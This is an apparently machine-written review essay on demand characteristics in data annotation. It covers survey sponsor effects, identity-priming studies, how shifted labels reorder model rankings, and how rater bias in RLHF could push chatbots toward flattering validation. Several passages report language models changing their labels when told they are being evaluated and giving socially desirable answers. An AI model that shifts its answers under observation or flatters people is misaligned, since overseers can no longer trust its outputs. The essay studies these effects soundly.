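A demand characteristic is a cue in a task that reveals to participants what answer the researcher expects. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term for everything that reveals an experiment's hypothesis, from campus rumours to the procedure. For example, if students take the same test before and after a treatment, they will realise that the researcher expects their scores to change.

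Orne thought participants act on such cues because they want the research to succeed. In informal trials, acquaintances who had agreed to do an experimenter a favour typically asked "Why?" when told to do five push-ups, while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?". In a more rigorous trial, participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group had a panic button, as in experiments on sensory deprivation, while the other was told it was only a control group. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted from the cues alone on 13 of 14 measures, although only six differences passed a lenient test of significance.

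According to Orne, people respond to such cues largely without realizing it. An annotator influenced by a cue may therefore sincerely believe the label they report, which makes the cue's influence harder to separate from their private judgement.

Crowd workers probably care less than Orne's students about whether a study succeeds, and more about whether the requester approves their work. Both motives give people a reason to look for the expected answer. Even in an ordinary labelling project, which has no hypothesis to confirm, a title such as "Hate speech detection" suggests that there is hate speech to find.

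### Experiments on sponsors and titles

No published experiment appears to have varied only the requester's name or the title of a text-labelling task. The closest is a web survey in which people judged whether situations at work were sexual harassment. Galesic and Tourangeau (2007), in *What is Sexual Harassment?*, randomly assigned respondents to see it as either a "Sexual Harassment Survey" from Women Against Sexual Harassment or a "Work Atmosphere Study" from the Work Environment Institute.

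*The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who saw a survey title and sponsor that referred to harassment rated every situation as more likely to be harassment, including the innocuous ones. The situations ranged from a colleague emailing someone a nude picture to a colleague not sharing important information.

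Galesic and Tourangeau offer three explanations. Respondents may give the answers they think the sponsor will find useful, use the sponsor and title to interpret an ambiguous question, or remember relevant incidents more easily. The sponsor and title could therefore affect three of the four steps of answering a question: comprehension, retrieval and the final response. An annotator who sees "Hate speech detection" above a mild joke about immigrants might likewise read the joke more harshly and still label it honestly. Because the title and sponsor changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

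Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues varied the sponsor of a survey about gun control. They invited 3,000 people who had answered a web survey to take another a month later, without telling them the two were connected. When the second survey came from a "National Coalition of Gun Owners", respondents supported gun control less than they had in the first. Those who liked the sponsor were also less likely to give the same answer to every item in a grid, a common sign of carelessness. A sponsor's name may therefore affect the answers people give and the care they take.

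Other experiments have found little effect. Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014), in *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, expected partisan sponsors to have dramatic effects but found only minor ones in three experiments. Leeper and Thorson (2019), in *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, compared a university sponsor with a marketing firm and found no evidence that the sponsor affected carelessness, demand characteristics or socially desirable answers. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for demand effects in studies with over 12,000 participants and argued that several features of online survey experiments make them robust to such effects.

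These results may be compatible if a sponsor matters most when people are unsure what a question means. Voters who know which candidate they prefer don't need a sponsor's name to interpret the question, and "marketing firm" doesn't imply any particular answer. Harassment is vaguely defined, and a campaign group's name suggests what should count as harassment. If this is right, a requester's name or a task's title would affect labels for ambiguous posts more than those for obvious threats, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

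### A conversation about lived experience before labelling

A task can also cue annotators to answer from a particular part of their identity. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested this in text labelling in *Activating the Annotator*. They point out that a demographic form can record that an annotator is a migrant without prompting the annotator to recall any experience of migration while reading a post.

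Their alternative starts with a short description of a public dispute, such as a town hall meeting about housing for undocumented migrants. A chatbot then asks the annotator a few questions about their connection to the subject. A language model turns the answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which the annotator reviews and can reopen while labelling.

The researchers recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of them chosen for direct experience of the topic they would label. Sixty had the conversation and 44 did not. Each person labelled ten posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful", for a total of 1,040 labels. They also explained each label and rated how relevant their own identity or experience felt to the post.

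The 30 posts were artificial and deliberately difficult. They contained no slurs, and the researchers kept only those that people with direct experience of the targeted group would plausibly read differently than others would. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

| Measure | With the conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
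| Share of labels that were "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Share of labels that were "not harmful" | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Mean relevance of own identity, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Mean entropy per post, in bits | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.066 | 0.111 |

Entropy measures how evenly annotators spread their labels over the options. If $p_k$ is the share of annotators who choose option $k$, the entropy is

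$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

which is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and about 2.32 bits if annotators use all five equally. Krippendorff's alpha was close to 0, the level expected by chance, in both groups. Munir and colleagues expected this, because they had chosen posts that would divide readers.

People who had the conversation found more harm and disagreed more. The researchers compared one average per person and got p-values of 0.029 for harm ratings and 0.041 for the relevance of identity. Having relevant experience seemed to matter less than being asked about it. People chosen for their experience found the posts more relevant to them, but their harm ratings did not differ detectably from other people's.

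### Whether more disagreement rules out a demand characteristic

Munir and colleagues recognise that the higher harm ratings could come from a demand characteristic. Someone who has just read about a hostile dispute and discussed it with a chatbot may suspect that the researchers want them to find harm. Their main argument against this is that the labels became more varied. If the conversation had simply taught annotators to give a particular answer, they would have agreed with each other more.

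That argument works only if most annotators follow the cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of annotators would call a post "not harmful", 40% "likely not harmful", 30% "ambiguous" and 10% "likely harmful". The mean rating is 2.3 and the entropy is 1.85 bits. Now suppose one annotator in ten, regardless of their own view, answers "clearly harmful" because they think the researchers want that answer. The mean rises to 2.57 and the entropy to 2.13 bits, even though the cue pushed everyone it affected in the same direction. Entropy would fall below its original level only if more than about 54% of annotators followed the cue.

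Annotators may also disagree about what the cue means. Orne wrote that people form many different guesses about an experiment's purpose when it is unclear, and that they may lean away from the expected result when the purpose is too obvious. In this experiment, the conversation also encouraged annotators to answer from their own experience. Because their experiences differed, trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted could have made their labels vary more.

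The results by topic weaken the argument further. For posts about religion, the mean harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33, but the spread of labels stayed roughly the same. Posts that combined several topics, such as immigration and women's rights, showed a similar but smaller shift, from 2.91 to 3.27. For posts about gender, the mean barely changed (2.94 to 2.88), while entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, the largest increase of any category. The extra disagreement on gender is therefore not evidence that the higher harm ratings on religion were free of demand characteristics. Each category had only six to ten posts, and Munir and colleagues present these differences as descriptive.

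Agreement didn't fall for every topic either. Among the 56 people who labelled posts about immigration, alpha was slightly higher with the conversation (0.096) than without it (0.082). The overall drop came from religion and gender, where each group had only 12 annotators.

Carelessness is a less likely cause of the spread. Annotators who had the conversation wrote explanations about as long as the others did, and the time they spent on each post did not differ significantly. In a sample of 240 explanations from 24 people, however, 50.8% of those written after the conversation appealed to the annotator's own experience, group membership or familiarity with similar rhetoric, compared with 20.8% of those written without it.

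This could mean that annotators drew on knowledge they would otherwise have left unused, or that they thought the researchers wanted to hear about their lives. Two of the 12 people sampled from the conversation group ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. The researchers also checked 12 of the accounts of annotators' lives against the conversations and found that five contained something the conversation did not support. Some annotators may therefore have been answering partly from a language model's version of their experience.

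Munir and colleagues accept that some of the increase in identity ratings may reflect demand, because annotators in that group knew the study was about lived experience. They argue that the harm ratings and entropy do not depend on self-report. But a harm rating is also an answer the annotator chooses, and these annotators knew what the study was about when they chose it.

The groups also differed in several ways at once. Only one group read the description of a dispute, talked to the chatbot, received an account of their experience and saw lived experience mentioned in the introduction. That group also described their connection to the topic before labelling, while the others did so afterwards. A third group that spent the same time chatting about an unrelated subject would have helped to separate the effect of the personal questions from that of a longer, more engaging task. It would also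 take little effort to run Orne's preferred check, which is to show the materials to people who won't label anything and ask them what they think the researchers hope to find.

The experiment provides good evidence that what happens before labelling can change the labels people report for the same posts, but much weaker evidence about whether their private judgements changed. The size of the effect probably won't carry over to ordinary datasets, because the researchers chose posts on which an annotator's background was most likely to matter. The experiment also doesn't show that a short demographic form would have the same effect as a guided conversation. Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use a procedure like theirs to manufacture the label distribution they want.

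### Annotators who felt exposed

Identity questions also change how much the requester knows about the annotator. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) studied what they call reflexive annotating, in which annotators consider how their social position affects each judgement. Thirty crowd workers first gave their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, and tagged each passage with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view. Five later gave interviews.

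Some annotators changed their minds during the task. One rated the job advertisement "very fair" but later wrote that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. The questions may have helped this annotator notice a real problem, but they may also have made the annotator expect one. The study had no group that rated the texts without the questions.

Some interviewees found the questions uncomfortable. One became emotional when recalling childhood experiences, but said that being able to type the details at a computer made the task much more comfortable. Another felt guilty about the advantages of being white. A third was uneasy about sharing intimate information until reassured that the recruitment platform would not pass it on.

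Other annotators wrote very little, in one case just the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues think these annotators deliberately put in less effort because they were uncomfortable, doubted that identity was relevant, or felt pressure to work quickly. Since they interviewed only five people, they can't rule out that some of the others were simply in a hurry. Requesters who ask about identity to get more thoughtful labels could get less thoughtful ones from the people who find the questions most intrusive.

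Arzberger and colleagues also warn that a combination of personal details can identify someone, even if the data contains no names. An annotator who has just told the requester about their ethnicity, disability and childhood is less anonymous than one who has supplied only a worker ID. If the next post is about people like them, they may also expect the requester to read their label as a statement about themselves.

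## How changed labels alter the measured performance of models

Developers compare models by counting how often each one gives the reference label. If annotators' social context changes those labels, the scores change even though the models have not, and a different model may score highest. No published study appears to have measured both a social pressure on annotators and its effect on a ranking of models. However, the effect follows from how the scores are calculated, and several datasets show how far rankings move when labels change for other reasons.

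### From private judgements to reported labels

Let $q_j(z)$ be the share of annotators whose private judgement of text $j$ is the label $z$. Let $r_c(y \mid z)$ be the chance that someone with that judgement reports the label $y$ in social context $c$. The reported label distribution is then

$$p_{j,c}(y) = \sum_z q_j(z)\, r_c(y \mid z).$$

For each possible private judgement, the formula multiplies the share of annotators who hold it by the chance that they report $y$. It then adds up the results.

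With only two labels, the formula needs two reporting rates. Let $a$ be the chance that someone who privately finds a post harmless reports it as toxic, and $b$ the chance that someone who privately finds it toxic reports it as harmless. If a share $q$ of annotators privately find the post toxic, the share who report it as toxic is

$$(1-b)\,q + a\,(1-q).$$

Suppose everyone in the invented anonymous team reports their private judgement, so $a$ and $b$ are both 0. In the named team, one in five annotators who privately see no toxicity label the post toxic anyway, so $a$ is 0.2. If 45% of annotators privately find a post toxic, the named team's toxic share is 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.56. These rates are invented because nobody has measured them for text labels.

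The example applies the same rates to every post, although people would probably edit their answers more for a joke about immigrants than for a rant about parking. It also assumes that the team's situation does not affect annotators' private judgements. If a colleague's argument persuades someone, $q$ itself changes.

The named team's labels alone aren't enough to detect this shift, because the whole team shares it. A reported share of 56% could equally arise if 56% of the team privately found the post toxic and everyone answered candidly.

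### Why more annotators do not remove a shared shift

Requesters often deal with unreliable labels by collecting more of them. This reduces random error, such as a misclick or a small panel that happens to include three unusually strict people. The reported share on the post above typically misses its expected value of 56% by about 22 percentage points with five annotators, 5 points with 100, and half a point with 10,000. But however many annotators label the post, the expected share stays 11 points above the 45% who privately found it toxic.

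For the majority label, extra annotators can even make matters worse:

| Annotators for the post | Chance of a "toxic" majority, anonymous team | Chance of a "toxic" majority, named team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 61% |
| 101 | 16% | 89% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A small named team would still call this post "not toxic" about 40% of the time by chance, while a very large one would almost never do so.

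Survey researchers know this problem well. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues studied a Facebook survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May 2021, it put the share of vaccinated American adults at 70%, while official figures put it at 53%, according to Harvard (2021). The survey's size made its margin of error tiny but did not reduce the 17-point error. Averaging can't reduce either this error or the shift in the named team, although the first came from who answered and the second comes from what people report.

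Chew and colleagues give a related example in their error model, in which two annotators both label a false health claim "unverifiable" on their first and second attempts. Adding annotators or repeating the labeling would not correct a mistake caused by the text itself.

### Two datasets with different winners

Suppose two very large teams each label the same 100 posts, and two models, A and B, label them as well. The models give the same label on 80 posts and differ on the other 20.

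| Number of posts | Toxic share, anonymous team | Toxic share, named team | Reference label, anonymous team | Reference label, named team | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 36% | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| 20 | 45% | 56% | not toxic | toxic | not toxic | toxic |
| 40 | 80% | 84% | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |

Model A scores 100% against the anonymous team's labels, and model B scores 80%. The scores are reversed against the named team's labels. A developer would therefore release A if they had the first dataset and B if they had the second, even though both datasets have the same posts, instructions and number of annotators.

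The difference would be hard to spot from the agreement figures. Two randomly chosen members of the anonymous team give the same label 64.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.0% in the named team. Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.29 for the anonymous team and 0.19 for the named team. Both scores are poor but ordinary for subjective labels, and the crowd labels for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage had a similar range. Agreement falls slightly in this example, but pressure can also raise it, as it did when annotators hid a minority view to protect their pay.

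Pressure of the same strength in the other direction would not change any reference label. In an office where people are mocked for being oversensitive, if one in five of those who privately find a post toxic reported it as harmless, the toxic shares would fall to 16%, 36% and 64%, and each majority would stay the same. This pressure changes the majority label only for posts that between 50% and 62.5% of annotators privately find toxic, and this collection has none. Equal pressure towards "toxic" changes the label for posts with private shares between 37.5% and 50%. The damage therefore depends on how many posts fall within the range that the pressure can change, as well as on how strongly annotators feel watched.

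The example exaggerates the effect by using very large teams and models that match them perfectly. With five annotators per post, many labels would differ by chance from those a large team would give. Model A would then average about 87% against the anonymous team's labels, and model B 84%. Against the named team's labels, A would average 76% and B 81%. The models' ranking still reverses on average, but the gaps are small enough that a single set of 100 posts could easily produce the opposite ranking.

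### Scoring methods that keep the disagreement

A small shift in annotators' labels can change the majority label, so a developer could instead score models against the share of annotators who chose each label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a series of shared tasks, Learning with Disagreements, that score models this way. Their measures include the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares.

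This makes the penalty proportionate but doesn't remove the shift. A model that predicts the anonymous team's shares exactly has an average distance of 0 from that team's labels and about 0.20 from the named team's. These distances are reversed for a model that predicts the named team's shares exactly, so the two sets of labels rank the models in opposite orders. The distribution also reflects changes on all 100 posts, whereas the majority label changed on only 20.

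Another approach estimates how each annotator tends to err. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a table, of the same form as $r_c(y \mid z)$, with the probability that they report each label at each level of true quality. It estimates the tables and the quality levels together from the labels, then gives a model partial credit where the right answer remains uncertain. If an annotator habitually gives low marks to answers they know are good, those marks count for less.

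Bonagiri and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, majority vote can't give perfectly stable rankings if even one item's label depends on a single vote. Leaving out the deciding annotator changes the label, which may change the order of two closely matched models. The researchers' own method becomes stable as the number of items grows, if its assumptions about annotators are correct.

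A ranking is stable here if it stays the same when the developer uses only some of the original annotators. Nearly all large random subsets of the named team would put model B first, so that ranking would count as stable. The method also assumes that each item has one true level of quality. In the toxicity example, annotators privately disagree about the same post, so the method has to treat some of their honest judgements as errors. It uses no independent evidence about which judgements were honest.

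### How far rankings move in real datasets

Two models' scores differ only because of items they answer differently, so changing the reference label on any other item moves both scores equally. If there are two possible labels, changing the label on an item they answer differently takes a point from one model and gives it to the other. In the example, 20 such changes turned a 20-point lead into a 20-point deficit. A lead of two percentage points disappears if 1% of all labels change against the leader on items where the models disagree.

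Many individual labels can change without affecting how models rank. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared labels from crowd workers and screened experts who judged the same pairs of chatbot responses. On 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the crowd workers and experts chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both sets of labels still produced the same ranking of the six models.

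Jha then calculated how likely the ranking was to change. Switching pools typically changed the gap between two models by 2.6 percentage points. The two closest models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of trading places. If models were evenly spread over the same range of scores and the changes for each model were independent, the probability that at least one would change rank would be 28% with six models, 86% with ten, and over 99.9% with twenty. Jha compared different kinds of people rather than different social situations, and with only two annotators in each pool, some of the opposite verdicts must be due to chance. But whatever the cause, a change of a few points in the labels is more likely to alter a ranking when the models' scores are close together.

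Showing annotators a model's answers has reversed the ranking of two models. *CroissantMiner* (2026) describes a benchmark for extracting structured information about datasets from research papers. Annotators created the labels by correcting answers from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers repeated the work on ten papers, starting with answers from another model, GPT-5.4. Sonnet scored higher against the labels that began with its own answers (0.824 to 0.673), while GPT-5.4 scored higher against the labels that began with its answers (0.930 to 0.634).

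Each label came from a majority vote of three people, but voting did not remove the influence of the starting answers, which all three had seen. The remaining systems kept much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90), which suggests that the starting answers mainly favoured the model that wrote them. Ten papers are too few to say how large this advantage usually is. The task is also more factual than toxicity labelling, and the answers came from a model instead of a colleague. Even so, this is the closest real case to the invented example, because the better-scoring model changed when the researchers changed whose answers annotators saw.

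Ordinary labelling errors can reorder a leaderboard too. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) corrected 100 test items for systems that turn questions into database queries, then rescored 16 systems. Some moved up or down by nine places, and one rose from seventh to first. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.32. The errors they describe are technical, such as counting kindergarten pupils in answer to a question about grades 1 to 12, and show no sign that annotators were trying to please colleagues.

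At the other extreme, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) simulated annotation errors in a test of when language models decide to act. Errors at the observed rate left the rankings almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.98, but moved every model's estimated threshold towards acting. Rankings can therefore stay stable while the estimates behind them are wrong, which would matter to someone who wants to know how much toxic content a filter misses, and not just which filter is best.

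### Screen layout and annotation sensitivity

An experiment on screen design provides better evidence that the circumstances of labelling affect text models. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase for how data collection methods affect labels and the models trained on them. They recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a labelling task. In every version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using the same definitions.

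The researchers then trained the language model BERT separately on each version's labels. They repeated the training ten times and tested the models on 750 held-out tweets, using labels from all five versions. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. A model that always predicts "no" therefore scores 0.5.

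| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
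| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Annotators who answered both questions on one screen labeled the fewest tweets as hateful and the fewest as offensive. They may have picked one label and moved on, although the instructions allowed both. Seeing the two options side by side may also have made them think harder about the difference between hateful and merely offensive tweets. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

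Annotators who worked through all their tweets twice tended to use a label less if it came in the second round. Fatigue is one possible reason. Beck, Eckman and colleagues likewise found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that judgements depend on the order in which people see the items. Beck (2025) summarises that work in *Improving Annotation Quality* and says that people became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they went on.

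Developers can't correct for the layout effects with a simple rule. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues summarise, annotators found offensive language in 40.0% of tweets when both questions shared a screen, and in 33.8% to 35.4% when the questions were on separate screens. In the newer experiment, separating the questions raised that share instead.

The model results only partly fit the invented example. Models did not score best on test labels from the version of the task that produced their training labels, as they should have if each had learned the habits of its own annotators. The version used for the test labels affected scores noticeably, particularly on a measure of how well a model ranks tweets from least to most likely to deserve a label. The version used for the training labels made less difference. Some test sets were harder for all the models, which doesn't necessarily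 change the order of the models' scores.

One likely reason is that the models made many errors, and a classifier like that may not learn a shift of a few percentage points. Kern and colleagues also trained and tested on individual labels rather than majority votes, which can turn small differences into opposite answers. When they compared each tweet's most common label across versions, agreement on hate speech was fairly low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.60. However, with three annotators per tweet, two groups using the *same* screen would also have disagreed fairly often, and the experiment had no such pair of groups to compare.

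The experiment shows that people from the same pool, given the same tweets and definitions, can produce datasets that differ enough to change models' scores. It doesn't test social pressure, because the five versions did not vary who could identify the annotators, who saw their labels or what would follow from them. The effect of social pressure could be larger or smaller than that of moving a question to another screen.

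### When labels train a chatbot

Labels can do more damage if developers use them to set a model's goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A shift in the raters' choices can therefore become part of the chatbot's goal.

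Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this could happen when raters work under prolonged strain. They suggest that distressed raters may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Their argument begins with the same arithmetic as the toxicity example. If a share $f$ of comparisons comes from raters under strain, and strain changes the chance of choosing a response by $\delta$, the overall chance becomes

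$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the chance without strain. With $f$ = 0.20 and $\delta$ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%, however many raters take part.

Shared working conditions can also make raters' choices correlated. Suppose a company uses 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and the correlation between choices within a group is 0.1. These raters supply only about as much independent information as 48 unconnected people. The correlation doesn't change the average shift of three points, but it makes the shift harder to measure. Adding raters to the same groups would help less than adding the same number of unconnected raters.

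Training can then enlarge the shift. A reward model that fits the 53% exactly gives the favoured response an advantage of about 0.12 on its internal scale. The chatbot's training includes a penalty, $\lambda$, for departing from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the reward advantage multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, for example, even odds would rise to about 3.3 to 1, and the chatbot would prefer that response 77% of the time. Real training seldom reaches this ideal, so the calculation predicts the direction of the shift more reliably than its size.

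A normal test of the reward model could miss all of this. Developers often test the model on comparisons they held back from training. If the same raters made those comparisons, the test labels would contain the same shift, and the model would score higher for predicting it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. They have no rater data, and their values for $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see more disturbing material than most people who compare chatbot responses. Strain also differs from fear of a rejected task or a colleague's opinion, and it might change what raters privately prefer rather than what they report. The equations would apply equally to any influence that pushes many raters in one direction, so they show what such an influence could do if it exists.

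### When a model does the labelling

Developers and social scientists increasingly use language models to assign labels. Models don't face the social and financial pressures that human annotators do, but their makers train them to give answers that people approve of, which may favour some labels over others. If one model labels an entire dataset, its tendencies apply to every text, and labelling the texts again with the same model doesn't provide an independent check.

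In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models for social desirability bias on six tweet-labelling tasks, using four prompts for each task. On two of the tasks, the models erred in opposite directions. Given only the basic instructions, Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3.1% of inoffensive ones. Mistral missed 5.1% of hateful tweets but labelled 60.4% of the others hateful. On tweets about abortion, all three models leaned towards the neutral label. According to the reference labels, 67.5% of these tweets were against abortion, but the models labelled between 27.9% and 43.9% that way.

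Errors in both directions can cancel out in a total. Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of tweets in the hate speech task were hateful, exactly matching the reference labels, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the rest. A researcher who checked only the total would not have seen these errors.

One prompt gave the model something like an audience by describing it as committed to safety and fairness and saying that it was being evaluated for alignment with human values. With this prompt, Mistral labeled fewer tweets as against abortion (37.1% instead of 43.9%), while a third model, Qwen, labeled slightly more that way (46.1% instead of 43.9%). All three models labeled slightly fewer texts as hate speech than with the basic prompt. A cue about who is judging the answers can therefore change a model's labels, but it doesn't consistently bring them closer to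 the reference labels.

It is debatable whether these errors should be called social desirability bias. If missing offensive tweets, flagging harmless ones and choosing neutral labels all count as trying to look good, almost any error would. Zephyr may have a higher threshold for labeling a tweet offensive, or it may be bad at the task. The three models also differ in too many ways to attribute the errors to a particular stage of training, and they are far weaker than today's best models, which may have different error rates.

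Experiments on other kinds of judgement make the explanation more plausible. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave people and eleven language models short descriptions of invented individuals and asked, for example, how socially close they could imagine being to them. The descriptions varied several characteristics at once, which reduces social desirability bias in people by making the purpose less obvious. The human participants rated Muslims less favourably. Some models did the reverse, and rated people from Syria above people from Poland or Ukraine. Models trained to follow instructions favoured marginalised groups most strongly, even though bias against such groups persisted in less explicit tests. Hiding the purpose of a task may therefore do little to reduce social desirability bias in a model that reacts to the mention of a group.

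In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) give a model the same personality questionnaire twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make a good impression, and measure the difference. This shows how far a model's answers can move towards what people approve of, but it doesn't establish that the "honest" answers are a private judgement of the kind a person has.

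In Kotte's study, "error" means disagreement with human labels. The people who gave those labels also worked in some social context, which may have shifted their labels too. A model that recognised hate speech correctly would appear to overcorrect if these annotators had hesitated to call tweets hateful, or appear lenient if they had flagged tweets to be safe.

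## Testing whether social context has shifted a dataset

A researcher can't tell from one dataset whether an audience shifted the labels, because all the annotators may have shifted in the same way. The most direct test is to randomly assign annotators to one of two social contexts and have both groups label the same texts. Nobody appears to have published such a test on text labels, but experiments on the design of labelling tasks have nearly the same form, and much of their method can be reused.

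### Changing one audience at a time

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether annotators label posts differently when colleagues can see their names. Two groups of annotators can open a file of their colleagues' labels after submitting a batch, but only one group's file includes names. In both groups, the requester knows who everyone is, and the public never sees the file. If the researcher hid the whole file from the anonymous group, those annotators would also lose the chance to learn from colleagues' answers, and a difference in the labels could come from either the anonymity or the missing file.

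The researcher recruits everyone from one pool and tells them before they agree to take part that colleagues may see names beside labels. The researcher then assigns people to groups at random. If annotators learned about the names after assignment, the shyest might leave the named group, and those who stayed would no longer be comparable with the anonymous group. One neutral sentence about the names is enough, since a long explanation would reveal the experiment's purpose.

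Crowdsourcing platforms make it hard to isolate the effect of social context. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, posted versions of a text-classification task one after another, as many requesters would. Of their workers, 38% came back for more than one task, and these people worked faster. Three countries supplied 48.1% of the judgements. When the researchers ran the same version twice, the time per decision fell from 24 seconds to 14, even among new workers. A requester who had posted an anonymous version first and a named version second could have mistaken that drop for an effect of the names.

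Ramírez and colleagues solved the problem with a server that recognised returning workers by their browsers and assigned new workers to versions at random. They also recommend running each version at different times of day and over several weeks. In a test of anonymity, this tracking means the researcher can still promise that colleagues won't learn who gave a label, but can't honestly promise that nobody could find out.

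Both groups get the same posts, instructions, pay and layout. Kern and colleagues' comparison of screen designs for labelling hate speech is a useful template. They chose 3,000 tweets from a collection of 25,000 to include both tweets that earlier annotators had agreed on and tweets they had not. That mix matters here too, because majority labels change mainly on posts that divide annotators. The researchers asked about demographics after the labelling, when the questions could no longer influence the labels, and found no meaningful imbalance between the groups.

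The test should include some posts with an obvious label, such as a weather report or an explicit threat, because annotators who skim will make mistakes on those too. If both groups label these posts equally well and differ only on jokes about immigrants, carelessness is a poor explanation for the difference.

Annotators can react only to an audience they know about. Many students in Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous groups hadn't realised that the others couldn't identify them, so the researcher should ask annotators at the end who could have connected a label with their name. If 70% of the named group and 20% of the anonymous group think colleagues could, and only that belief matters, an effect of 10 percentage points will look like one of 5. Dropping the people who answered wrongly could bias the comparison, since those who noticed the names may also read the posts more carefully. It is better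 to compare everyone in their assigned groups and report the answers alongside the results.

### Comparing the labels and the models

The researcher first compares the two groups' shares of "toxic" labels. To find out how large a gap chance alone could produce, they can shuffle the annotators between the groups several thousand times, keeping each person's labels together, and recalculate the gap each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

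Overall shares can match even when the labels differ. For example, named annotators might flag more jokes about immigrants but fewer insults aimed at politicians than they would if they were anonymous. The researcher should therefore also calculate the gap for each post and use the same shuffles to check whether those gaps are larger than expected by chance.

The last comparison scores the same models against each group's reference labels. A group with 2,080 labels and five annotators per post covers 416 posts. If two models disagree on a fifth of those posts, only about 83 posts determine which model scores higher. An experiment large enough to detect a shift in labels may therefore be too small to detect a change in how the models rank.

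A second anonymous group would help with all three comparisons, because the difference between the two anonymous groups would show how much labels and rankings vary even when the social context is the same.

Comparing two contexts can show that labels depend on context, but not how much they would vary across all the contexts annotators work in. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, a 2026 paper on labelling by language models, makes the same point about comparing two task designs. It also found that design changes affected a model's labels 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. A researcher who pilots an audience experiment on a language model could therefore misjudge the effect to expect from people.

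### How many annotators the test needs

Suppose the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise in toxic labels from 30% to 40%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five, and would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty if there were none. The number of independent labels needed in each group is

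$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 353.$$

The two numbers in the first bracket are values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much individual labels vary. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Detecting a difference between 30% and 35% takes about 1,374 labels.

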